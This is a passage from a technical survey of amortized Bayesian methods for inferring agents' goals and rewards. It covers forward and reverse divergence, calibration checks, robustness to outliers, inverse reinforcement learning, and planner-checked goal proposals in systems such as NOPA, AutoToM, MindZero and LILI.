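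The 0.12 nats doesn't include simulator error, which can be larger. If agents that want pink are about four times as common in reality as in the simulator, the correct answer for real agents is 70% and 30%. The faulty network gives this answer, while exact inference with the simulator's prior is off by 0.15 nats.

The direction of an error also matters. An assistant that estimates a probability at 70% when the correct posterior is 90% may ask an unnecessary question. If it makes the reverse error, it may act without asking. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) similarly argues that in science, too much certainty can lead researchers to reject a correct theory, while too little can only stop them from rejecting a wrong one.

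### Covering every goal or settling on one

The order of $p$ and $q$ in the divergence changes what a network learns. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, derive a training objective from each order. With the *forward* divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the objective is

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid g)}\big[-\log q_\phi(g\mid\tau)\big],$$

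which is the loss from the corridor. It needs only simulated pairs of goals and trajectories. With the *reverse* divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, it is

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim q_\phi(g\mid\tau)}\big[\log q_\phi(g\mid\tau)-\log p(\tau,g)\big].$$

*Variational* methods use this objective. It needs no labelled goals and can use trajectories from any source, but it depends on $p(\tau,g)$, which requires an explicit planner to compute.

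The forward divergence weights errors by $p$. The loss is very large if the network gives almost no probability to a plausible goal, so the network learns to cover every plausible goal. The reverse divergence weights errors by $q$. A goal that gets no probability from the network adds nothing to the loss, while probability on an implausible goal adds a lot, so the network can put its probability on one plausible goal and drop the others.

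Suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be about three squares to the left or about three squares to the right, with a standard deviation of half a square around each location. The network can output only a single normal distribution.

| Network's answer | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Centred in the middle, standard deviation 3.04 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Centred on the right-hand place, standard deviation 0.5 | 35.3 | 0.7 |

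Forward training produces the wide distribution, and reverse training produces the narrow one. The narrow distribution is dangerous for an assistant because half the time it assigns high probability to the wrong goal and gives no sign that another goal was possible. The wide distribution at least shows uncertainty, but it peaks in the middle, where the goal almost certainly isn't.

A more flexible output format could represent both places, but reverse training may still miss one of them. Mittal and colleagues had networks infer the centres of two clusters of points. Swapping the clusters' names doesn't change the data, so the posterior has two peaks. They measured the squared Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the network's samples would have to move to match a reference from slow sampling. With single normal distributions, the distance was about 2.4 for forward training and 3.0 for reverse.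 A flexible format reduced the distance to between 1.2 and 1.8 for forward training, but it stayed at 3.0 for reverse.

Yet the networks with reverse training were better at placing a centre near each data point. Their average loss was about 0.5, against 0.65 for forward training with the flexible format. This task needs only one of the two equivalent answers, so a network can do it well even if it misses half of the posterior.

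Reverse training also did better on problems with many unknowns, and when the data came from a process that differed from the model. In one such test, the prediction error was 14.7 with forward training and 0.16 with reverse, falling to 0.07 when the reverse-trained network was trained on the actual data. Forward training is still the safer choice when a few distinct goals compete.

### Checking calibration

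The exact posterior is often too expensive to compute, so researchers test something weaker. A network is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all cases in which it gives a goal a probability of $c$, that goal should be the true one in a share $c$ of them:

$$P\big(g\text{ is the true goal}\;\big|\;q(g\mid\tau)=c\big)=c.$$

A calibration test can detect errors in a network's posterior, but passing it doesn't show that the posterior is correct. A network that outputs 70% whenever the exact answer is 90% fails the test. If it also outputs 70% in equally many cases where the exact answer is 50%, it passes, although its answers are on average 0.10 nats from the exact posterior. An observer that ignores behaviour and always reports how common each goal is also passes.

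For continuous quantities, such as an agent's reward for the blue object, a common test is *simulation-based calibration*. In the version that *OneFlowSBI* (2026) uses, it would work like this for an observer of agents:

1. Draw a true reward from the prior.
2. Simulate an agent with that reward and record its trajectory.
3. Give the trajectory to the network and draw 399 samples from its posterior.
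4. Count how many samples are lower than the true reward. This count, the rank, lies between 0 and 399.
5. Repeat with many simulated agents and plot the ranks.

If the network's posterior is exact, the true reward is one more draw from the same distribution as the samples, so all 400 ranks are equally likely. If the posterior is too narrow, the true reward often falls outside the range of the samples, and the ranks cluster at both ends. If it is too wide, they cluster in the middle.

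*OneFlowSBI* reports nearly calibrated posteriors on most of its test problems. The clear exception was a problem with 92 coordinates of irrelevant noise, where the posterior was overconfident.

### Passing at home and failing elsewhere

Simulation-based calibration draws its test cases from the training simulator, so it cannot detect errors in that simulator. For example, a network might have learned the exact posterior for corridor agents that step towards their goal with probability 0.8. We could test it after three steps on those agents, and then on clumsier ones that step towards their goal with probability 0.6.

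| Steps observed | Network's probability for the likelier goal | How often it is right on its own population | How often it is right on clumsier agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same way | 98.5% | 98.5% | 77% |
| Two one way, one the other | 80% | 80% | 60% |

On the population it was trained on, the network is perfectly calibrated and right 90% of the time. Its weights and the meaning of its output stay the same when it is tested on the clumsier agents, but its accuracy falls to 65% while its average confidence is still 85%.

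A single observation can have a similar effect if it comes from a process missing from the simulator. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) studied this in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*. They used the drift diffusion model, in which a person choosing quickly between two answers accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary. The model's parameters include the speed at which evidence accumulates, the distance between the boundaries (how much evidence the person requires), and the time spent seeing the stimulus and pressing the key. These parameters describe how the person decides more than the reward they seek.

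On clean simulated data, the network was about as accurate as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow method that draws samples from the posterior. The typical error for the speed parameter was 0.113 for the network and 0.115 for MCMC. The network also passed simulation-based calibration.

The researchers then trained a second network for a somewhat richer version of the model and added responses that the model could not explain, such as random key presses. One extreme response among 100 in an experimental condition severely distorted the network's estimates. Short responses made people appear more cautious than they were, and several of them together produced impossible, negative estimates of the time for seeing and responding.

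Exact inference can fail in the same way. In a simpler test, the network estimated the mean of a normal distribution from 20 observations. Adding one observation of 100 shifts the exact posterior mean by $100/22\approx4.5$, and the network's estimates followed the exact ones almost perfectly. The error came from the model, which did not allow for outliers, rather than from the network's approximation.

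Wu and colleagues therefore trained a new network on simulated data with outliers. They replaced 10% of responses with random choices whose response times came from a distribution with many extreme values. The new network gave acceptable estimates until about 25% of responses were contaminated. On clean data, it was 12–24% less accurate than the original, depending on the parameter.

They also applied both networks to real data from three people who judged whether patterns were bright or dark. People normally require less evidence when told to hurry. Only the robust network recovered this effect from the raw data. A theory-of-mind network might need similar training to cope with a person who is briefly distracted, though a designer would have to decide what distraction looks like in a trajectory.

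### Posteriors over rewards

A reward function is harder to infer than which of a few goals someone has, because it assigns a number to every state. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced a variational method called AVRIL. One network takes a state and outputs a normal distribution over its reward, and another learns the values $Q(s,a)$ that explain the demonstrator's actions. Training requires the reward implied by the $Q$ values, $Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')$, to be likely under the first network's distribution. This avoids solving a planning problem for every candidate reward.

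Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a flaw in this design. AVRIL learns only a single estimate of the $Q$ values. Its rewards have to agree with that one estimate, so their distribution is much too narrow. Their own method, QVIRL, learns a joint normal distribution over the $Q$ values instead and obtains the reward distribution from it through

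$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

Computing rewards from $Q$ values takes one step, whereas the opposite direction requires planning.

They compared both methods with 5,000 MCMC samples from the true posterior in each of 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds. The evidence in each world was five demonstrations, each five steps long, by a simulated Boltzmann-rational agent.

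| Measure | MCMC | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the reward posterior from MCMC | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Distance of predicted action probabilities from MCMC | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Score of a policy planned for the average inferred reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

In the last row, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. AVRIL's predictions of the agent's actions were almost as close to the reference as QVIRL's, so comparing those predictions alone would give little reason to prefer QVIRL. But AVRIL's 90% intervals missed nearly half of the true rewards, and a system that planned with its average rewards scored worse than a random policy.

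AVRIL normally acts on its learned $Q$ values rather than its inferred rewards, and Chan and van der Schaar found its performance competitive with other imitation methods. Its reward posterior depends heavily on a setting for how closely the two networks must agree. The posterior returns to the prior if this constraint is too loose and shrinks to a point if it is too tight. Bajgar and colleagues chose the setting that brought AVRIL closest to the MCMC samples on ten other gridworlds, so the comparison favoured AVRIL.

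AVRIL and QVIRL fit a separate network to each demonstrator, sharing weights only across states. AVRIL's overconfidence therefore doesn't come from using one network for many agents. It is closer to an approximation gap, and a theory-of-mind network could have an amortization gap as well. The simulated agents also matched the assumed planner exactly, including its $\beta$ of 2, so QVIRL's 90.1% is evidence that it approximates the posterior well but doesn't show that it would infer correctly from people who make systematic mistakes.

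### Amortizing the planner

A network can also do the agent's planning, while an exact or slow method does the inference. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach for tasks such as throwing a bean bag at a target. Its model of a person has a prior belief about how far away targets are, noise in perception and movement, and a cost for missing. For most cost functions, no formula gives the best action, so the researchers trained a network to output it for any combination of these parameters, by minimising the cost itself. They then inferred each person's parameters with MCMC, using the network to compute the person's decisions.

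Training the network took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples for 60 throws took 10 seconds. In a test with 100 simulated sets of parameters and a cost function with a known formula, inference with the network recovered the parameters as accurately as inference with the formula. This method has no amortized posterior that could be overconfident. Errors in the network still affect the posterior, but a researcher can check the network's actions against numerical solutions.

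The posterior can still be uninformative. A person may throw short because they believe targets are usually near, or because they particularly want to avoid overshooting. In simulations, the two explanations produced similar throws, so the posterior spread across both. This ambiguity comes from the behaviour, so a more accurate network would not resolve it. Straub and colleagues reduced it by simulating 45 throws at each of two levels of visibility instead of 90 at one level. This separated the belief from the wish to avoid overshooting much better, because a prior belief has more influence when the target is hard to see.

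### Repairing the answer

The most direct repair is to refine each answer at test time. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes starting from the network's answer and improving it for the observation at hand. Refinement can remove the amortization gap and training error, but not an approximation gap, because the output format stays the same. It needs an explicit planner to score the candidates, and it uses some of the time that amortization saved. With two goals, the refinement is just Bayes' rule. A related repair reweights the network's samples.

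The designer can build an ensemble without a planner by training several networks from different random seeds and averaging their answers. The average has a log loss no higher than the members' mean loss, and disagreement among them is a sign that training did not settle the answer. Bayesian neural networks similarly average over many plausible settings of the weights, and Delaunoy found that they reduced overconfidence even with few simulations. But ensemble members trained on the same population can all give the same wrong answer, such as 98.5% for an agent that is clumsier than any in training.

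Other methods change the training objective to make the network more cautious. Laplante and colleagues replace the average loss with the worst loss over a range of datasets close to the simulated one, which improved calibration on standard test problems when there were few simulations. Delaunoy describes a penalty called balancing that pushes networks towards calibrated or underconfident answers. These methods make errors less harmful, but they don't identify the goals a network has overlooked.

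*Self-consistency losses* use behaviour whose true goals nobody knows. They rest on a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

$$p(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau\mid g)\,p(g)}{p(g\mid\tau)}.$$

The left-hand side does not depend on the goal, so the right-hand side must be the same for every goal. Suppose two goals are equally common, and the observed path has a probability of 0.09 under blue and 0.01 under pink. With the exact posterior of 90% and 10%, both ratios are 0.05. With the network's 70% and 30%, they are 0.064 and 0.017, which reveals the error without anyone knowing the agent's goal. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, turn the mismatch into a loss,

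$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}}=\operatorname{Var}_{g}\big[\log p(\tau\mid g)+\log p(g)-\log q(g\mid\tau)\big],$$

and average it over the observed data. They first train a network on simulations and then continue with this loss on real data.

In their experiments, this brought the posteriors closer to those from MCMC, but training on one dataset after another could undo earlier gains. In a regression problem with nine real datasets and a simulated one, the network ended up worse overall than before it was trained on any real data. Keeping a small sample from each earlier dataset and training on it again largely prevented this. In a study of human response times, training on later datasets did not noticeably worsen the network's results on earlier ones, perhaps because the datasets resembled one another.

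Self-consistency can reduce the amortization gap and training error on real inputs, including inputs unlike the simulations, but it cannot correct the assumptions in $p(\tau\mid g)$ and $p(g)$. If those describe careful agents, the loss trains the network towards the careful-agent posterior even when the agents are clumsy. It can also fail to correct a posterior that is missing a goal, because Mishra and colleagues draw the values they compare from the network's current posterior. A goal with almost no probability there is rarely compared.

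The remaining option is to identify unfamiliar inputs and withhold the answer. A designer can compare the embedding of a new trajectory with those from training, or monitor the log loss, which would detect the guard who patrols the corridor. Neither check would detect the agent heading for the door next to the blue object, because the agent's path looks familiar.

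## Using a network to propose goals and a planner to check them

Several systems are designed to reweight a network's samples. The network proposes a few goals that might explain the behaviour, and inverse planning scores only those, which saves most of the planning when there are hundreds of possible goals. The planner's scores can correct even large errors in the network's probabilities, but the network has to propose the right goal often enough for the planner to score it.

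### Weighting the suggestions

The standard method is *importance sampling*. The network's output for a trajectory $\tau$ serves as the *proposal distribution* $q(g\mid\tau)$, and the program draws $N$ candidate goals from it. Each candidate, also called a particle, gets a weight, and a goal's estimated probability is its share of the total:

$$w_i=\frac{P(g_i)\,P(\tau\mid g_i)}{q(g_i\mid\tau)},\qquad \hat P(g\mid\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

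The numerator is the prior times the planner's likelihood, as in Bayes' rule. The division compensates for the network suggesting some goals more often than others.

Suppose an agent in the maze is equally likely to want the blue, pink or green object. The network rates blue as the most likely goal, but the planner calculates that the agent's path is ten times less likely if the goal is blue than if it is pink or green.

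| Goal | Network's proposal | Planner's likelihood | Weight per draw | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.0095 | 5% |
| Pink | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 48% |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.33 | 48% |

In 1,000 draws, blue comes up about 700 times, pink 250 times and green 50 times. The total weights are about 6.7, 67 and 67, which give the exact posterior and correct the network's bias towards blue.

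With ten draws, the result is much less reliable. The chance that none of them is green is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. Pink then gets about 85% on average instead of 48%, and the weights don't show that a goal is missing. Green can also get too much weight. If the ten draws contain seven blues, two pinks and one green, green gets 69% and pink only 28%.

When the list of distinct goals is short, a program can avoid this second error by scoring each suggested goal once, as prior times likelihood, without dividing by anything. Drawing green once is then enough to get the exact answer. Extra draws take little computation because the planner runs only once for each distinct goal, and 59 draws reduce the chance of missing green to below 5%. The program can also draw half of the candidates uniformly from all goals, in which case ten draws miss green only 12% of the time. Uniform draws help little if there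 are 800 goals, and draws from the network will never produce a goal to which it gives zero probability.

### Inferring what Bob thinks Alice wants

Good suggestions save the most computation when each candidate takes a lot of it to score, as in *nested* inference, where the observer has to infer what one agent infers about another.

Suppose Alice wants to put two blocks next to each other. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, but has to infer from her movements which blocks she wants. An observer watches both and has to decide whether Bob is helping or hindering. If Bob carries a red block towards a yellow one, he is helping if he thinks Alice wants those two together, but may be hindering if he thinks she wants the red one somewhere else. To score either explanation, the observer has to simulate Bob's inference about Alice, which requires planning for each of her possible goals, and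 each further level of reasoning multiplies the computation.

Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, trained a separate goal network for each level, starting at the bottom. The network for one level makes it cheaper to simulate training examples for the next. In simplified notation, and for equally likely goals, the weight of a candidate is

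$$w=\frac{\sum_{a_j}p(s\mid a_i,a_j)\,\pi_j(a_j\mid b_j,\theta_j)}{q(s\mid o_i,a_i)\,q(\theta_j\mid o_i,a_i)}.$$

Agent $i$ has made observations $o_i$ and taken actions $a_i$, and is reasoning about agent $j$, whose goal is $\theta_j$. The world has gone through the states $s$, and the planner gives probability $\pi_j$ to $j$'s actions $a_j$. The reasoning is nested because $j$'s belief about $i$, written $b_j$, is itself a set of weighted candidates from the network one level down.

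The block world has 10 blocks on a 20-by-20 grid, so Alice has 45 possible pairs of blocks to aim for. Bob has two possible aims, which makes 90 hypotheses in total. With only 6 particles, the observer identified Bob's aim about as accurately as exact inference over all 90. Accuracy was much lower when the suggestions were drawn uniformly at random instead of from the network.

The network that suggested Alice's goals was right only about 17% of the time, which is poor for a final answer but nearly eight times better than picking one of 45 pairs at random. The observer had to infer Bob's aim, and it considered both possibilities every time, so the correct one was always among its candidates. A wrong guess about Alice's blocks may do little harm if it leads to the same conclusion about Bob.

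Adding more particles hardly improved accuracy, but it brought the observer's probabilities closer to the exact ones. A few particles can therefore be enough to identify the most likely goal but not to estimate its probability accurately. An assistant deciding whether to help now or wait needs that probability as well as the goal.

The other test used a simulated road junction with three cars. Each driver wants to go straight on, turn left or turn right, and cannot see cars hidden behind buildings or other cars. A driver who infers that another has not noticed a nearby car may honk. In one episode, the observer inferred that the green car's driver wanted to turn left and believed the red car's driver had not seen the green car. It correctly predicted a honk. Inference with 9 particles predicted drivers' next actions about as accurately as exact inference, which needed 72.

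ToMnet did much worse in both worlds. In the block world, its accuracy rose more slowly and levelled off lower. At the junction, its accuracy fell as the cars approached one another and had to coordinate, and it never predicted a honk correctly. Jha and colleagues attribute these results to ToMnet's lack of planning and explicit nested reasoning. Their own method had a large advantage, though, because it scored candidates with the same kind of planner that had produced the test agents' behaviour. The comparison therefore shows how much a correct planner helps, but gives less evidence about how the method performs when the planner is only roughly right.

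Two further tests differed from the training conditions, one with a fourth car and one with a driver who ignored other cars. The method still clearly outperformed ToMnet and uniform suggestions.

### Helping before the goal is certain

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes a household assistant that uses goal suggestions and planning. In a simulated flat, a main agent does a chore such as setting the table or filling the dishwasher, and a helper tries to speed it up without being told the goal. A goal specifies how many of which objects should go where, for example three plates, three forks and three wine glasses on the kitchen table. The five kinds of chore allow 661 different goals.

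The helper's inference works as follows:

1. A network compares the flat's initial state with its current state, and the program draws 20 goals from the network's output.
2. For each goal, a planner predicts what the main agent would do in the next 15 steps.
3. After each action by the main agent, the program discards every candidate whose predicted plan does not contain that action.
4. When no candidates remain, or the 15 steps are over, the program draws 20 new goals based on the latest state.

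The network receives only two snapshots of the flat rather than the whole history because it was trained on agents that worked alone. A helper changes what happens, so a full history would look unlike anything in the training data.

NOPA keeps or discards each candidate and counts all survivors equally. It doesn't calculate importance weights, which would divide by the proposal probability, so the network's proposal probabilities affect the result. In the maze, suppose that a predicted plan contains the agent's next action with a probability of 0.02 for blue and 0.2 for pink and green. Filtering many candidates this way would leave 19% blue, 68% pink and 14% green, whereas the exact posterior is 5%, 48% and 48%. The filtered result would be correct if the network's 70%, 25% and 5% had been the right probabilities before that action. NOPA treats the network's output as an up-to-date prior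 and uses the planner only to test it against later actions.

The filter still removes many bad suggestions. In one episode, the main agent walked towards the dishwasher at step 2, and the program dropped goals involving nearby food. At step 8 the agent took a fork, which suggested that it was setting the table, and the helper set off to fetch a plate. At step 10 the agent walked to the kitchen table, which showed that this was the location.

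To choose what to do, the helper considers many small subgoals $e$, such as "a plate is on the kitchen table" or "the main agent is holding a plate", and picks the one with the highest value:

$$V(e)=w_r\,p(e)\max\big(L_M(e)-L_H(e),\,0\big)-w_c\,L_H(e)-w_m\,\Delta(e).$$

Here $p(e)$ is the share of candidates in which the subgoal occurs, either in the goal or on the way to it. $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the numbers of steps the main agent and the helper would need to achieve the subgoal, and $\Delta$ is how much further the subgoal would take the flat from its initial state. The weights $w_r$ and $w_c$ are both 1.

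Suppose 18 of the 20 candidates need a plate, nine of them on the kitchen table and nine on the coffee table. Putting it on the kitchen table would take the main agent 16 steps and the helper 8, so the value, leaving out the last term, is $0.45\times8-8=-4.4$. Getting the plate into the main agent's hands would take the main agent 12 steps and the helper 5. This subgoal occurs in all 18 candidates, so its value is $0.9\times7-5=1.3$. Uncertainty about the goal therefore leads the helper to give more cautious help, handing over the plate and leaving the choice of table to the main agent.

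The helper can also put things back. If it is carrying a fork and later evidence shows that the table has enough forks, returning the fork reduces $\Delta$. Without this option, the speed-up was only slightly smaller, but the helper caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the flat.

Puig and colleagues tested the system on 100 chores in two flats that had not appeared in training. It sped up the work more than any alternative except a helper that was given the goal. Removing either half of the inference made it clearly worse. Sampling goals uniformly instead of from the network produced poor proposals, and without the planner's filter the helper took much longer to settle on the right goal. Acting only on the network's most likely goal also worked less well than checking several candidates, and the difference was larger when the network was less accurate because it had trained on 300 episodes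 instead of 6,000.

The main agent in these tests was again a program that used the simulator's built-in planner, which NOPA also uses for its predictions. In a smaller trial, ten people took its place and did ten of the chores, either alone or with one of three helpers, without knowing which. NOPA again came first, ahead of a helper that relied on the network's most likely goal and one that pursued a random goal.

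NOPA's speed-up with people did not differ significantly from its speed-up with the simulated agent ($t(9)=0.87$, $p=0.40$), but this does not show that it works equally well with both. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported statistic includes zero, but also a difference 3.6 times as large as the one observed. To show equivalence, the researchers would have needed to decide in advance how large a difference was negligible, then run enough trials to rule out a larger one. The participants were also doing assigned chores, with goals of the kind the network had trained on.

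### Any word in the dictionary

People's goals rarely come from a list. Block Words, the word-guessing experiment by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is closer to an open-ended problem because the observer isn't given a list of words that someone might be spelling with the lettered blocks. The program proposes words using a simple model of letter sequences, which completes the partial words already on the table.

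If someone has stacked the letters "ink", for example, "pink" is an obvious goal to propose. But if they then put a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, since they would have to move the T before using the P. The letter model would still propose "pink", and only the planner can lower its probability.

Unlike NOPA, this program uses importance weights. After every action, it draws $N$ new words, scores each against all the actions so far, and divides the score by the probability of suggesting that word. It multiplies the weights of older candidates by the likelihood of the latest action, then resamples the whole collection down to $N$. This procedure is a *particle filter*. Because new words are scored against the whole history, a word first suggested late can still become the most probable candidate.

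The table gives the computing time per observed action and the average probability of the correct word. The careful planner uses a better search method and replans after every action instead of every second one.

| Method | Seconds per action | Probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, fast planner | 7.31 | 15.3% |
| Exact inference, careful planner | 37.95 | 18.6% |
| 20 candidates, fast planner | 0.44 | 17.3% |
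| 20 candidates, careful planner | 2.14 | 20.4% |
| 20 suggestions, no planner | 0.001 | 14.7% |

Sampling beats exact inference partly because exact inference spreads its probability over hundreds of words. Leaving out most of them increases the share of the rest, which raises the score whenever the correct word is among them. A run that misses the correct word loses little under this measure, since it scores 0% instead of perhaps 15%, whereas its log loss would be infinite. The researchers also chose the 16 test scenarios by hand, so the words did not come from the prior that exact inference assumes.

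Individual runs can differ widely from these averages. With the fast planner, the standard deviation of the estimate was 22 percentage points for 2 candidates and 5 points for 50.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the program mainly as a model of how people make such guesses. They asked 100 people to watch the stacking and type as many guesses as they liked, with a bonus that shrank with each additional guess. The researchers then measured the overlap between the model's distribution over words and the participants', where 1 means identical. The sampling program scored 0.33–0.36, exact inference 0.31 and suggestions without a planner 0.30–0.32. The overlap between two random halves of the participants was 0.44.

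These differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the program's settings to increase this same overlap. Stronger evidence comes from the scenarios built like the "pink" example, where suggestions alone lead to irrational guesses. In those scenarios, both people and the sampling program were considerably more accurate than suggestions without a planner, so people seem to check their ideas against the actions.

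People also missed goals in the way importance sampling predicts. In one scenario the word was "chump", and the stacking made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most participants did not think of "chump" until the last step, and the program with two candidates did not propose it until then either. Exact inference gave the word a substantial probability two steps earlier, despite its low prior.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

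Unlike a letter model, which can only suggest words, a language model can suggest goals and beliefs for almost any situation. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one for nearly every step of inverse planning. Given a story or a description of a scene, the language model selects the relevant hidden variables, suggests a few values for each, and estimates probabilities, such as how likely someone with a given belief and goal is to take an action. The system then combines these probabilities into a posterior using ordinary arithmetic. With GPT-4o, it averaged 80.9% on five theory-of-mind benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone.

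If the posterior is too spread out, AutoToM adds variables or earlier events, as long as the gain in certainty outweighs a penalty for complexity. This procedure favours confident posteriors, which can still be wrong. The check is also less independent than in NOPA, because one language model supplies both the hypotheses and the likelihoods. If the model fails to propose a strange but real motive, it may also give that motive a low likelihood when someone else suggests it.

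Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, try to measure whether the suggestions are complete. Their system helps a person to steer a robot arm with a joystick. A language model repeatedly suggests what the person may want to do next, such as opening the oven or cleaning a plate, and the system stops collecting suggestions when their estimated coverage reaches 95%:

$$\hat C=1-\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

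Here $n$ is the number of suggestions and $f_1$ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. If two goals have come up only once in 40 suggestions, the coverage is 95%. Coverage estimates the chance that the language model's next suggestion will repeat an earlier one, not the chance that the person's goal is on the list. For example, someone may want to microwave a wet sponge to disinfect it. Coverage can reach 100% even if the language model never suggests this goal.

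A second safeguard compares the direction in which the person pushes the joystick with the movement that each suggested goal would require. If the two differ by more than 90 degrees for every goal, the system gives no help and reports the failure to the language model, which then suggests new goals. This works when the person's real goal lies in a different direction from all the suggested ones. If the microwave is next to the sink, however, moving towards it also fits the suggested goal of washing the sponge, so the safeguard is not triggered.

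The system also limits the damage from a wrong inference. It helps only when one goal has a weight above 80%, and even then the robot contributes 10% of the movement, so the person can always override it. In a study with 12 participants, tasks took about as long as with the joystick alone, but people spent less of that time steering. Eleven of the 12 preferred this system to the joystick and two other forms of assistance.

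### Moving the check into training

Even a few planning runs at every step can be too slow for live assistance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, use the planner only while training a language model. The model reads the behaviour so far and writes down several hypotheses $g_i$ with probabilities $q_i$. It learns by reinforcement learning, and needs no labels for people's true goals. The reward is

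$$R=\sum_i q_i\log\big[P(\tau\mid g_i)\,P(g_i)\big]-\sum_i q_i\log q_i.$$

For a given list of goals, the reward is highest when each $q_i$ is proportional to prior times likelihood, which gives the exact posterior among the listed goals. The reward then equals the logarithm of the sum of these products over the listed goals, so including more of the plausible goals increases it. In the maze example, the reward is −2.71 for a list with only pink and −2.01 for a list with pink and green. Adding blue, which is unlikely, raises the reward only to −1.97.

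The second sum is the entropy of the probabilities. Without it, the list with pink and green would also score −2.71, so keeping both would have no advantage. On the household task from NOPA, removing the entropy term reduced the speed-up from 19.1% to 5.2%. Allowing only one hypothesis reduced it to 10.3%.

The prior counteracts the tendency of likelihood alone to favour overly broad goals. For example, the hypothesis that a person wants every object in the flat would explain whatever they pick up. In the household task, a language model evaluates whether each goal makes sense and also estimates the likelihoods in place of a planner.

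After training, the model answers in one pass. In a trial with 12 people, help from a small trained model sped up household tasks by 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training and 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model. The difference between the trained model and Gemini was not significant ($p=0.24$), but as in NOPA's trial, this does not establish whether the two are equally good. During use, there is no longer a planner to correct any errors the trained model makes about people unlike those in its training data.

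### When the planner is wrong

With more draws, importance sampling approaches the posterior under the assumed planner, regardless of the network's proposals. This helps only if the planner is more accurate than the network.

In the maze, the planner gave the agent's path a probability of 0.02 if the goal was blue, because the path was an inefficient way to get there. Suppose instead that the agent follows walls and would take this path 90% of the time if it wanted blue. With the other two likelihoods unchanged, the correct probability for blue is $0.9/1.3$, or 69%. A network trained on such agents might well have learned this, and its estimate of 70% would be almost right. The planner's check lowers that estimate to 5%, and taking more draws doesn't correct the error because it only reduces the random variation around 5%.

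In Block Words, using the careful planner raised the average probability of the correct word by up to three percentage points, while increasing the number of candidates from 2 to 50 hardly changed it.

Errors in the checking step are easiest to see when the possible answers are supplied in advance. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used questions about videos of someone searching for household objects. Language models estimated how likely the person's actions were under each possible answer. The correct answer was always among the candidates, so mistakes had to come from the likelihood estimates or from misreading the scene. Without special training, accuracy was 65.2% with a model of 8 billion parameters and 69.4% with one of 405 billion.

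The researchers then trained a small model on simulated household behaviour. They multiplied the large model's probability for each action by the ratio of the small model's probability after this training to its probability before. Their best system scored 81.3%, compared with 93.0% for people. The correction improved the check, but it reflects behaviour in that household simulator and could make the check less accurate for people who behave differently.

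A designer can at least compare the network's probability for each goal with the planner's. If a goal drops from 70% to 5% after the planner's check, one of the two estimates is badly wrong. The network's suggestion may be poor, or the planner's estimate may be wrong because the agent follows walls. The drop would look the same in both cases, so the designer needs further evidence about how the agent plans.

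## Learned representations of a human partner's strategy

A robot that repeatedly interacts with the same person can do without the candidate goals and the model of how the person plans that a system needs to check goals against a planner. It compresses its recent experience with that person into a short vector, called a *latent strategy*, and conditions its actions on that vector. The numbers in the vector have no preassigned meanings such as "wants the red block", and the robot never estimates the person's reward. The vector resembles ToMnet's character embedding, but what it has to contain depends on the robot's own task.

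### How LILI works

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, call their version LILI, for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. They give the example of an autonomous car that meets the same commuter every day. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, the commuter slows down the first time but may overtake the next day. LILI assumes that the partner keeps one strategy $z^i$ throughout encounter $i$ and then updates it in response to what happened:

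$$z^{i+1}\sim f(\cdot\mid z^i,\tau^i).$$

Here $\tau^i$ is the robot's own record of the encounter, made up of its states, actions and rewards. The method has four parts:

1. An encoder turns the last encounter into a prediction of the partner's next strategy, $z^{i+1}=\mathcal{E}_\phi(\tau^i)$, which consists of eight numbers.
2. A decoder uses these numbers to predict what the robot will experience in the next encounter. This replaces labels for strategies, which nobody has. Encoder and decoder together maximise
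$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p_{\phi,\psi}\big(s^i_{t+1},r^i_t\mid s^i_t,a^i_t,\tau^{i-1}\big).$$
If the robot's reward depends on which lane the commuter takes, the eight numbers have to carry information about the lane.
3. A policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,z^i)$ chooses the robot's actions. It learns by reinforcement learning, which also adjusts the encoder.
4. The policy maximises the return summed over all encounters, with later ones discounted by $\gamma$:
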